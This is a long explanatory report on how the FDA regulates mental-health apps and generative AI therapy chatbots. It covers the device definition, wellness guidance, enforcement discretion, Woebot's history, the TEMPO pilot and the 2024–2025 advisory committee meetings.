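# The FDA's General-Wellness Policy and Enforcement Discretion as a Precedent for AI Therapy Chatbots

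## How the FDA decides which mental-health apps it regulates

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines, most food and medical devices in the United States. Medical devices can include software. The makers of many devices must show the FDA that their product is safe and effective before selling it, a step called premarket review. Most mental-health apps have never gone through it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an FDA briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, reports that there were tens of thousands of apps that monitor or support mental health, but that the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices. The agency had by then authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health.

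A company can sell a chatbot that talks people through depression without showing the FDA any evidence about it. The law allows this in large part because regulation depends more on how the maker describes the product than on what the product does in use.

### What makes an app a medical device

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the statute behind most of the FDA's powers, an instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body by non-chemical means. This includes software unless another part of the Act excludes it. Whether the product works doesn't matter at this stage, so an app sold as a cure for depression is a device even if it is useless. An effective app may fall outside the definition if its maker sells it for another purpose.

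Under the FDA regulation *Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR, a product's intended use depends on the company's objective intent, not its private intentions. The FDA may infer that intent from labels, advertisements, statements by company representatives, the product's design, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it. It may also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose it has never advertised. The regulation makes an exception for companies whose devices are authorized or exempt, when the only evidence against them is their knowledge that health professionals use those devices in unapproved ways. That exception offers little protection for a consumer chatbot with no authorization, so on paper a company that knows its users treat the chatbot as a therapist faces some risk of regulation.

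The FDA added the words about design in its 2021 final rule on intended use. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) quotes the rule's preamble, where the agency presented them as its longstanding policy. If a chatbot gives each user a depression questionnaire and then a course of cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talking treatment, that design is evidence of a medical purpose even if the app-store page mentions only stress.

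Courts have been more cautious. According to a National Law Review analysis of the regulation's earlier wording, judges have, with very limited exceptions, decided intended use from the claims a manufacturer makes when promoting its product. A manufacturer that words those claims carefully has therefore had good reason to feel safe.

The FDA has sometimes tried to look past how a product is worded to what it does. WHOOP, which makes fitness trackers, sold a feature that estimated users' blood pressure and maintained that it was a wellness function. According to Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026), the FDA responded in a warning letter of July 14, 2025 that such estimates are "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of marketing. The agency could point to an existing category of regulated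 blood-pressure monitors. A category for computerized therapy also exists, so someone could make the same argument about a chatbot that delivers recognizable therapy. But six months after the letter, the FDA revised its guidance to allow some wellness products that display blood pressure, so the episode is weak evidence that the agency will be strict.

The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) treats the person who sets an app's specifications as its manufacturer. App stores, hosting services and suppliers of development tools are not manufacturers under the policy, nor is a phone company that does not market its phone for medical use. By analogy, a company that supplies a general-purpose language model would probably not be the manufacturer of a therapy app that someone else builds on it. However, the policy predates the wide use of such models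 and does not address this case.

### Excluded software and tolerated devices

The mental-health apps that people often call "unregulated" have one of two legal statuses. Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device. Other software is a device, or may be one, but the FDA has announced that it does not intend to enforce the rules against it, a policy called enforcement discretion.

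The 21st Century Cures Act created the exclusion on December 13, 2016, by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Paragraph (1)(B) excludes a software function from the definition of a medical device if it is intended for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating, preventing or otherwise dealing with a disease or condition. The test applies to each function separately. If an app has a mood diary that falls under the exclusion and a treatment program that does not, the FDA may regulate only the treatment program, although it may consider how the diary affects that program.

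The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) moved apps that send daily motivational tips to reduce stress from the list of devices under enforcement discretion to the list of products that are not devices. Software that links a healthy lifestyle to a named disease remained a device, because helping someone reduce the risk of a disease, or live with it, is related to preventing or mitigating it.

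The difference matters most when a product turns out to be dangerous. The FDA can end its enforcement discretion for a device simply by deciding to. Section 520(o)(3) also lets it bring some excluded software back under regulation, but only if it finds that a software function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publishes a proposed order with its evidence, takes public comments for at least 30 days and then issues a final order. In the statutory text on govinfo, this power does not cover wellness software, which is excluded under subparagraph (B). It covers only subparagraphs (C), (D) and (E), which deal with electronic patient records, the display of test results and device data, and decision support for clinicians. A footnote in the FDA's 2019 document describes the power as covering (A) to (D), which would include wellness software, but the statute controls.

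A separate clause, 520(o)(4)(C), lets the FDA regulate software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, there must be too little information to conclude that lighter controls would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The product must also either be held out for a use of substantial importance to health or present "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury". The FDA could try to use this clause against a wellness chatbot that was harming people. That would be a drastic step, because the chatbot would go from no device regulation to the strictest kind, which includes the most demanding form of premarket review.

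The agency could more easily argue that the chatbot's function was always related to treating a disease, so the exclusion never applied. Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017), written within weeks of the new law, noted that the FDA still had several ways to regulate exempted software. Those options are more limited for wellness software than for the other exempted kinds.

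### The general-wellness guidance

The FDA's current guidance on low-risk wellness products, *General Wellness* (2026), came out on January 6, 2026. It covers products that makers intend only for general wellness and that pose a low risk to users and other people. The agency's device center does not intend to examine these products to determine whether they are devices. If they are, it does not intend to check whether they comply with premarket review requirements or the rules on registration, labeling, manufacturing quality and injury reporting.

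The policy allows two kinds of claim. The first is about general health and does not mention disease, such as a claim about relaxation, stress management, sleep, self-esteem or mental acuity. The second may name a chronic disease, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle choice "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and only where the medical profession broadly accepts the connection. One of the FDA's examples is a claim that software that tracks sleep, work and exercise may, as part of a healthy lifestyle, help users live well with anxiety. The policy does not cover a claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder.

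A product fails the low-risk test if it is invasive, implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA also advises makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type. Its examples of products that fail all involve physical hazards: ultraviolet light from sunlamps, ruptured implants, laser burns, electrical stimulation of the nervous system, and infection from needles. A chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal user is unlike any of these examples, but the wording about interventions is broad enough to cover it. The FDA also recognizes this hazard in products it regulates. *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a set of slides from November 2025, names suicide as a possible harm when a generative AI therapy device misses a crisis.

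A chatbot that failed the guidance's low-risk test would not automatically become a device, because Congress put no such condition in the wellness exclusion itself. The maker could no longer rely on the FDA's promise not to examine the product, but the agency would still have to show that the software fell within the statutory definition of a device.

The policy has changed fairly little across its three versions. *General Wellness* (2016), which the FDA issued in July, a few months before the Cures Act, already had the two kinds of claim and the same risk test. The September 2019 revision aligned the policy with the Act. Software making only general-health claims became a non-device, while software mentioning a disease remained a device under enforcement discretion. The 2026 revision mainly concerns wearable sensors. It sets conditions under which a product may estimate blood pressure, blood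 glucose or similar values for wellness purposes. It also lets a product suggest seeing a professional when a reading is out of range, as long as the product doesn't name a disease. Honigman reports that the FDA's public briefing on the changes lasted under half an hour.

The 2026 text does not mention generative AI or chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) found that it does not specifically address AI-enabled products, and that developers and consumers do not always know when the policy covers them. A new passage could still affect chatbots. It excludes a product from the wellness category if its labeling, advertising, user interface or functionality includes references to specific diseases, or treatment guidance meant to direct medical management. The passage appears in the discussion of sensors and is hard to reconcile with the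 permission to mention anxiety or diabetes, so the FDA may have meant it only for sensors. Read literally, it would disqualify many chatbots once they answered a user's question about depression.

### Three tiers and three review routes

At a November 2025 meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, the FDA illustrated its approach with three mental-health apps, arranged by increasing risk (Guerrieri, 2025, *FDA Perspective*). An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress and promote a positive outlook is not a device. Enforcement discretion covers an app that helps people diagnosed with anxiety maintain their coping skills by offering a "Skill of the Day" they can open when anxiety rises. An app that provides computerized behavioral therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, is a device the FDA actively regulates.

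In the middle tier, the FDA's 2022 software policy extends enforcement discretion to software that helps patients manage their own condition "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions". Patients must be able to use such coaching software safely without active medical oversight. For serious conditions, the maker must not intend it to replace professional care or discourage people from seeking it. An FDA web page of examples includes coping-skills software for people diagnosed with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or obsessive compulsive disorder. Discretion does not extend to software that analyzes a particular patient's information and gives that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation.

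The top tier has its own regulation, 21 CFR 882.5801. As Scott's slides show, products authorized under it include reSET for substance use disorders, Somryst for chronic insomnia, Rejoyn for symptoms of major depression in people taking antidepressants, and Daylight for generalized anxiety disorder. All require a prescription. Their makers must supply clinical data and test the software. The labeling rules in FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* also require them to warn that the product is not a standalone therapy or a substitute for the patient's medication.

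Three main routes lead to authorization:

- **510(k) notification** is for low- to moderate-risk devices. The company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, which the FDA calls the predicate.
- **De Novo classification** is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA creates a new category and sets its controls, and later products can then use the first one as their predicate. reSET took this route in 2017.
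- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. The company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, without leaning on an earlier product.

The FDA generally exempts the lowest-risk devices from premarket review, though they remain subject to basic controls such as registration and injury reporting.

### One chatbot, three claims

Suppose a company builds a generative AI chatbot, one that writes each reply with a large language model, and considers three ways of advertising it. The chatbot is the same in each case.

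A chatbot advertised to "manage stress" is probably not a device. Stress management is on the FDA's list of general-wellness claims, and the statutory exclusion covers software that does nothing more. But a chatbot may do more. Users will tell it about their depression, it may respond with therapeutic techniques, and the company will probably know. The FDA could then argue from the chatbot's design and known use that its function is related to treatment. To do so, the agency would first have to examine the product, and the wellness guidance loosely commits it to not examining products it considers low-risk.

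A chatbot sold with the claim "Practise coping skills for your diagnosed anxiety" is likely a device, because the claim offers help managing a diagnosed condition. Whether the FDA would exercise enforcement discretion is less clear. A fixed library of breathing exercises would closely match the "Skill of the Day" example. A chatbot that reads a user's message about her panic attacks and suggests something for her to do is closer to giving patient-specific treatment recommendations, which the FDA regulates. The company would most likely classify its chatbot with the exercise library, and it could sell the product without asking whether the FDA agreed.

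A chatbot advertised with the claim "treats depression" is almost certainly a device, and the company needs FDA authorization before selling it. The existing category for computerized therapy covers prescription products used alongside a clinician's care, so it would be a poor fit if the company wanted to sell the chatbot over the counter as a complete treatment. In that case, the company would more plausibly use the De Novo pathway, or premarket approval if the FDA judged the risk too high for De Novo. For either route, the company should expect to run a clinical trial, which it could have avoided by advertising the chatbot for stress relief instead.

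### What enforcement discretion is worth in law

Enforcement discretion is a statement of what the FDA plans to do. Each guidance document includes a notice that it creates no rights for anyone and does not bind the FDA or the public. In its 2022 software policy, the FDA wrote that it does not intend to enforce the requirements "at this time". Products under enforcement discretion are therefore still legally devices, and their makers have no secure legal claim to continued discretion.

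The FDA can also widen its enforcement discretion, as it did for psychiatric software early in the pandemic. Covington's *FDA Issues COVID-19 Policy for Certain Digital Health Solutions* (2020) describes that policy, which seemed to rely partly on a physician's involvement. The FDA states in its wellness guidance that a product's inclusion does not establish that it has been shown to be safe or effective. *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024), an explainer from the National Institutes of Health, advises developers to use relevant testing standards and keep a quality management system even for products under enforcement discretion.

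People who want stricter enforcement have few ways to compel it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. That presumption does not hold where Congress has set guidelines for the agency to follow, and the Court did not decide whether it holds when an agency abandons its statutory duties altogether. A patients' group that asked a judge to order the FDA to act against a particular chatbot would probably lose, though a challenge to a standing policy might do somewhat better.

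Avoiding FDA review does not protect a company from other regulators or from lawsuits. States can pass and enforce their own laws, and an injured user can sue under state law for negligence or a defective product. A company that avoids review may even be more exposed to such suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval blocks many state-law damages claims against a device's maker. A company that never sought approval cannot raise that defense.

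## How light regulation passed from Woebot to generative AI chatbots

Woebot was one of the first therapy chatbots to find a large audience, and the FDA never reviewed the version that most people used. Its maker, later called Woebot Health, launched it on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Woebot was rule-based, meaning that staff wrote its replies in advance and a decision tree selected which one to send. It asked users how they felt, then took them through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, such as noticing a distorted thought and rewriting it.

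The first randomized trial of Woebot, co-authored by its founder, Alison Darcy, came out the same year. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a US university's social media. They gave 34 participants two weeks with Woebot and sent the other 36 a link to a government e-book on depression in college students. Afterwards the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire, and the e-book group averaged 13.7 (p = 0.017). Anxiety scores did not differ between the groups.

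This is thin evidence for a treatment, because participants knew which group they were in and 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. The trial is most relevant to the FDA because of who took part. The researchers called the students a nonclinical population, so they did not have to register the trial, yet 46% of the students scored as moderately severely or severely depressed. A company could honestly describe them as students looking for self-help or as people with symptoms of a disease, and its legal position would depend heavily on which description it chose.

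### A company that classified itself

Woebot Health's booklet for health systems, *Woebot, your behavioral health copilot* (2024), states that the company's adult and adolescent apps "are not evaluated, cleared or approved by FDA". The company counted 1.5 million users by then. It offers help with stress, low mood, loneliness and grief, which are mostly wellness terms. But it also pitches the app to primary care clinics as support for "your patients", and advertises that the app links to electronic medical records and collects depression and anxiety scores. The FDA could have treated those features as evidence of a medical purpose.

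The FDA does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether Woebot's consumer app was a device. The words "not evaluated" suggest that Woebot Health classified the app itself, but how it did so is less clear. Gallagher and Srinivasan (2023), in *AI at Woebot Health*, wrote only that the company's products came under "different regulatory guidelines". Digital Medicine Society's case study of the company, *Making behavioral health radically accessible*, describes an ambition to cover everything "from general wellness to FDA-cleared products".

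The most advanced attempt at a cleared product was WB001, an eight-week program for postpartum depression that combined cognitive behavioral therapy with elements of interpersonal psychotherapy. Woebot Health announced in May 2021 that the FDA had granted it Breakthrough Device designation. The company's chief clinical officer explained in *A Breakthrough for Postpartum Depression Treatment* that the designation allowed more frequent contact with the agency during development. It did not allow the company to sell WB001, which was still investigational, or mean that the FDA had found the program effective.

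Woebot Health then began a double-blind trial in women with mild to moderate postpartum depression, according to pharmaphorum's *DTx for women's mental health*. The trial database Ozmosi lists one WB001 trial as terminated and the product as not approved. The FDA did authorize another company's program for the same condition, MamaLift Plus, which appears in Scott's slides from November 2025.

Woebot Health shut down its app on June 30, 2025. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT, Aguilar (2025) reported Darcy's explanation that meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization was too costly and difficult. This was a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also added to the uncertainty by giving developers no guidance on how to test products built on large language models. Darcy kept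 a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid the FDA.

Nothing in Darcy's account suggests that the FDA ordered the app off the market. The company had classified the app as not needing authorization, and it had run for eight years without it. Darcy's explanation makes more sense as a description of a business decision. Woebot Health had spent years trying to turn a self-help app into an authorized treatment, and when that failed, it gave up the app as well. Darcy founded the company, so her account may leave out other commercial reasons for the closure.

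### The pandemic exception

For a few years the FDA was lenient even toward software that openly claimed to treat psychiatric disorders. Under a temporary policy issued on April 14, 2020, makers of such software did not have to submit a 510(k) notification, register with the agency or report corrections and removals. The policy also covered non-prescription versions of computerized therapy (Goodwin, *FDA's COVID-19 Enforcement Policy for Digital Health Devices for Treating Psychiatric Disorders*, 2020).

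The FDA's conditions, as Covington reported, required makers to test their software, analyze its hazards and protect it against cyberattacks. The labeling had to tell patients to contact a physician before using the product, and each user had to acknowledge that advice on screen. The agency continued to regulate products that claimed to treat a specific psychiatric condition and were meant to replace treatment sessions.

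The FDA originally set the policy to expire with the public health emergency, which ended on May 11, 2023. The agency's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) extended the policy for another 180 days, until early November.

Apps that presented themselves as wellness products had no such deadline, because they did not rely on the temporary policy. The 2020 document may even have given them more freedom, because in it the FDA listed software for reducing stress or feelings of isolation during the pandemic among the functions that are not devices. Companies that sell companion chatbots now also offer relief from loneliness, although the FDA's example was specific to the pandemic.

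### From written replies to generated ones

Woebot Health was wary of large language models at first, arguing in an article published after ChatGPT appeared that they were not ready for mental healthcare. Woebot could send only lines that the company's writers had composed and its clinicians had reviewed. A language model instead predicts likely next words, so it can invent facts. The company also cited chatbots that had called users bad people or declared love for them, and it called for regulation of products meant to support, treat or manage symptoms of mental illness.

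Generated replies create two problems for a regulatory approach based on claims. First, nobody can read all the replies in advance. A clinician can check a script before any user sees it, but the maker of a generative AI chatbot has to test a sample of replies, add filters and estimate how often the filters will fail. Second, the replies may change when a supplier updates the underlying model. The FDA noted in its November 2025 briefing paper that generative products can rely on models that are meant to change rapidly and may not themselves be devices.

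The other problem, which seems more serious, is that the advertised purpose of a generative chatbot is a much poorer guide to the conversations people have with it. A scripted stress-management app contains only what its writers put in it, so the maker's description is a fair guide to what the app does. A generative chatbot sold for stress management can discuss panic attacks, medication or suicide if a user mentions them, unless the maker has managed to block the subject.

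Gallagher and Srinivasan explained that Woebot Health was willing to use language models to interpret what a user had typed and then send a reply written by a person. The company eventually let models write the replies themselves, but only in studies overseen by an ethics board.

One of those studies was a two-week trial with 160 adults in October 2023, described in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025). One group used a version in which OpenAI models wrote replies inside a structured program, and the other used a rule-based version. In the generative version, software screened each message for signs of crisis before it reached a model and checked each reply before it reached the user. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups, but the generative version captured users' problems correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for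 the rule-based version.

The study team later read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke its rules against diagnosis, medical advice, offensive language and off-topic answers. But when one user reported feeling hungover, the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories", which none of the rules covered. The trial also excluded people who had a suicide plan or had attempted suicide in the past year, so it provides little evidence about the riskiest conversations.

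### How generative products came under the same approach

No single decision extended the wellness approach to generative AI. Congress and the FDA had based the rules on claims, functions and risk, without distinguishing between replies written by people and replies generated by a model. When companies began building mental-health apps on language models, they could describe the new apps in the same words as earlier ones and reach the same conclusion about their legal status.

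The FDA endorsed part of that reasoning in its November 2025 briefing paper. After restating its risk-based policy on software, the agency wrote, "This approach applies to generative AI-enabled products as well." It explained that some generative products are outside its authority and others are devices that it actively oversees. This helps companies whose chatbots are limited to wellness but hurts any company whose chatbot delivers treatment. The paper is explicitly a discussion document and neither sets policy nor proposes to change it.

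Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental-health conversations, is an example of a general-wellness product. Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* (2025) quotes the company's comment to the FDA that it aims to provide "general wellness by making mental health support more accessible". The opinion piece argues that Ash and similar apps are not devices because they do not claim to treat a condition, do not assess users before and after, and do not tailor medical interventions. But it also describes mental-health chatbots as offering exercises in the style of cognitive behavioral therapy.

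The research institute Data & Society argued in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) that many developers deliberately choose labels such as "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid device rules, and that language models regularly function as mental-health tools whatever the label. A disclaimer doesn't settle whether a product is legally a medical device, but the company can act on its own judgment until the FDA objects.

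Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants are even further from the FDA's reach. Their makers sell friendship, romance or help with everyday tasks and make no medical claims, so they have less need for a wellness disclaimer. People use them for mental health anyway. The law firm Steptoe cites a Harvard Business Review ranking that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI in 2025. Woebot reached about 1.5 million people in its entire existence, while more than a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide every week, according to an OpenAI disclosure that Steptoe also cites.

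Companies also have a commercial incentive to avoid FDA review. An article excerpted in the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Kids Are in Crisis. Could Chatbot Therapy Help?* describes companies spending heavily to satisfy the agency while new consumer chatbots appear every week without having to do so. It quotes Nicholas Jacobson, who directs a laboratory for AI and mental health at Dartmouth College, as saying that the FDA "wasn't built for these types of tools".

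### What kind of precedent this is

Later companies inherited a practice in which makers classify their own products and the FDA leaves most apparently low-risk apps alone. They also inherited an expectation that this will continue, and Darcy's plan to keep the next product away from the FDA relies on it. No court ruled on Woebot's status, and the FDA does not seem to have ruled on it either, so Woebot did not set a precedent in the legal sense.

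The light regulation of Woebot is a weaker precedent for generative AI than it may seem. The FDA may have judged Woebot's scripted exercises harmless, or it may never have looked at them. Either way, it did not weigh the risks of a public chatbot that writes its own replies, because Woebot Health, the company most often associated with light regulation, never released one.

### TEMPO and Limbic

In 2026 the FDA began to use enforcement discretion for digital treatments in a more controlled way, through a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards providers for improving the health of people with chronic conditions. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a manufacturer asks the agency not to enforce certain requirements for a particular device, and the agency decides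 case by case. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, one of which covers depression and anxiety.

A participant's product must meet the legal definition of a device, so its maker has to accept the classification that wellness companies try to avoid. The product must also be for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient care, and it must not pose a potential for serious risk to patients. The FDA asks promising applicants for:

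- evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help patients
- a plan to reduce risks and to collect and report data from real-world use
- performance goals and a statistical plan for measuring patient outcomes
- interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events and new risks
- a timeline for a marketing application, which the FDA expects participants to submit eventually.

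The discretion covers only care within ACCESS, so a company that wants to offer the same treatment to the general public still needs authorization. But TEMPO can be less strict than ordinary research in some respects, because manufacturers may ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics-board review, both of which applied in Woebot's generative trial.

Limbic was the first participant in the FDA pilot with an AI-led mental-health service. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes the service, Unpacked, as an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy in scheduled 20-minute phone calls. Patients are Medicare beneficiaries with clinically significant depression or anxiety, who can take part from a landline. A clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews their progress and session content, receives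 safety alerts in real time and can take over.

Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said the company submitted more than 100 pages of documentation to join, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. Limbic will collect data on outcomes, safety and how patients use the service. Fierce Healthcare writes that the data will help Limbic with authorization "when it decides to seek it". This wording makes the marketing application sound more optional than the FDA's terms do.

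MedTech Dive reported that the FDA selected Limbic and SonderMind, bringing the pilot to four participants. SonderMind's smartphone app supplements therapy or medication and is not for people experiencing suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. Unpacked also excludes people with any of several conditions. When a company sells a wellness chatbot to the public, no clinician screens users in a comparable way, and people in any of these groups may download it.

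### What the FDA has authorized

Permission to operate under TEMPO is different from authorization. Scott's slides list nine authorized digital devices for mental-health treatment: six behavioral therapy programs and three products for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The FDA described its authorized mental-health devices as using non-AI technologies. Steptoe repeated in mid-2026 that none of the authorized AI devices was for mental health, and the FDA does not appear to have authorized a generative AI therapy device since.

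That claim is questionable in its broad form and much safer when limited to treatment. In the same briefing paper, the FDA counts autism among mental illnesses and lists diagnosis aids for autism in children among its authorized mental-health devices. It says these aids analyze patient data to give clinicians a statistical estimate of whether a child may have autism. If any of them uses machine learning to do this, the FDA has authorized an AI device for mental health by its own definitions.

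The FDA has cleared at least one device in which patients talk to a language model, but it is for diabetes. According to Steptoe, the agency cleared UpDoc's app in December 2025, and the company announced it the following June as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". Patients speak or type to the app, which guides them through insulin adjustments under a plan their doctor has set. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators.

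UpDoc can keep its language model out of dosing decisions, but a therapy chatbot would be hard to divide this way because in talking therapy the conversation is a large part of the treatment. The closest equivalent is probably the arrangement Woebot Health favored in 2023, in which a model interprets the user's message and the chatbot sends a reply that a person wrote in advance.

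## What was argued at the FDA's advisory meetings in 2024 and 2025

The FDA has twice asked the outside experts on its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to handle generative AI in medical devices, the second time specifically about therapy chatbots. The committee's general function is to advise the agency (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting*, 2025), which does not have to follow its recommendations.

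### The 2024 meeting

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee first met on November 20 and 21, 2024, to discuss generative AI devices of every kind, from design to monitoring after sale. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, opened the meeting by stressing how hard the technology is to regulate, according to Medtech Insight's *Generative AI Devices The Focus Of First FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee*.

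Mental-health chatbots were a small part of the agenda. The FDA's briefing paper, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), mentions them as one use of generative AI that may meet the definition of a device. The paper gives more attention to intended use, and the FDA warned that its bounds can be difficult to confirm because a generative model can take on new and varied tasks. The agency then struggles to judge how risky the device is and which rules apply.

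The FDA summarized the committee's recommendations a year later. Several bear on chatbots:

- Makers should estimate how often a device hallucinates, meaning that it presents false content with confidence, and how serious its errors are.
- Users should know that they are dealing with generative AI, because human-like replies can lead people to rely on it too much.
- Makers should describe the underlying model, including its constraints and known ways of failing. Where a supplier discloses little, monitoring after sale matters more.
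- Makers should consider a limited release before a wide one, then track errors, harm to patients and any decline in performance.

This advice mostly concerns products that companies submit to the FDA, so it hardly touches wellness chatbots.

### The FDA's questions in November 2025

The second meeting took place online on November 6, 2025. The chair, Ami Bhatt, a cardiologist at the American College of Cardiology, said at the start that the meeting was "not focused on broadly available generative AI platforms" but on devices intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, official transcript, 2025). The formal questions therefore did not cover the products most people use, such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots.

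William Agnew, a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a June 2025 study in which 24% of language-model users had used one for mental health. He estimated that tens of millions of Americans might be using the models this way.

The FDA built its questions around a hypothetical patient, described in its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The patient has been diagnosed with major depressive disorder by a healthcare provider and is sometimes tearful as life gets more stressful. They have consistently refused therapy but are willing to try software. The provider prescribes a device for the patient to use alone at home. It uses a large language model to talk like a human therapist, and is a standalone treatment for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. This already goes beyond most of the digital treatments the FDA has authorized, which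 supplement ordinary care.

The agency then asked what would change if the maker sold the device over the counter, let it diagnose depression by itself, extended it to several conditions, or offered it to people aged 21 and under. Craven (2025) reports in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that committee members seemed shocked by the questions and at times lost for words.

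### What the committee advised

Members saw advantages in the prescription version, including earlier access to therapy for people in rural and under-resourced areas. They also wanted a good deal of human involvement. They said a clinician should first examine the patient thoroughly, since substance use or a metabolic illness can contribute to psychiatric symptoms, and that the patient and clinician should have a plan in case the symptoms get worse. The app could have a single-tap button for reaching emergency services or other support.

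The committee doubted waitlist trials, a common way of testing such products in which researchers compare people who get the app with people who get nothing until later. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist on the committee, was concerned that many studies of digital mental-health tools relied on waitlists or other inactive controls. A waitlist shows how many people would have recovered anyway, but it doesn't separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of expecting help or getting attention, which can be large in psychiatric trials. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), which serves as the approved minutes, reports that members supported stronger comparators.

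It is harder to decide what a chatbot should be compared with in a trial. Pamela Scott of the FDA had asked that morning what an ideal sham chatbot would look like, and the committee's recorded advice does not specify one. Patricia Arean, a clinical researcher and paid consultant to Slingshot AI, suggested that the comparison depends on the product's purpose. Researchers could test whether a chatbot meant to replace therapy is as good as therapy, or whether one for people who would otherwise wait or go untreated is better than waiting or usual care.

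Members also wanted trials to count the crises a chatbot misses, measure how well patients function in daily life, and exclude as few people as possible. They favored using chatbots under a clinician's oversight at first. The law firm Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes a step-by-step move from there to semi-autonomous use as the evidence permits.

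The committee considered every over-the-counter version significantly riskier than the prescription one. The FDA's minutes give its advice on each change:

| Proposed change | Committee's view | What it would want |
|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter sale to people already diagnosed with major depression | Worth considering only for mild cases | Evidence equivalent to that for supervised use, reliable checks on diagnosis and identity, long-term safety data |
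| Diagnosis and treatment of major depression without a clinician | Substantially riskier, because current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses, assess severity or detect suicidality | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomized trials, a way to stop or get help when the device is uncertain |
| The same for several conditions related to sadness | The riskiest option | A very high standard of evidence, validated biomarkers, long-term research |
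| Patients aged 21 and under | A much higher bar for prescription use, and strong discomfort with over-the-counter or autonomous use | Large pediatric trials involving specialists, continuous clinician oversight, strict limits on use |

Beyond safety, some members worried that if poorer patients got chatbots while others got human clinicians, the technology could deepen the inequality it was supposed to reduce.

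According to the minutes, members wanted precise definitions separating therapy from wellness in all of these scenarios. The FDA's 24-hour summary is narrower, reporting agreement especially for children and adolescents. In both accounts, the committee returned to a boundary that the formal questions had largely left out. Neither document defines that boundary or reports a recommendation to bring existing wellness chatbots under review. The advice did not itself change FDA policy.

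### Keeping wellness apps outside review

Thomas Hull, a clinical psychologist who leads research and development at Slingshot AI, gave the fullest defense of the current approach. He argued that generative AI is not a single technology and that a model designed for wellbeing need not carry the risks of a general-purpose chatbot. He offered his company's app, Ash, as a case study. Users see what Ash is for and what it cannot do before they download it and again when they open it. If they try to use it for diagnosis or treatment, the app reminds them that it isn't meant for that. It also directs people in crisis to human help.

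Hull said that in a ten-week study of Ash, conducted with a university, 72% of users reported feeling less lonely and the rest stayed the same. He said half of the users added at least one weekly outing with other people. He did not mention a comparison group, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the app.

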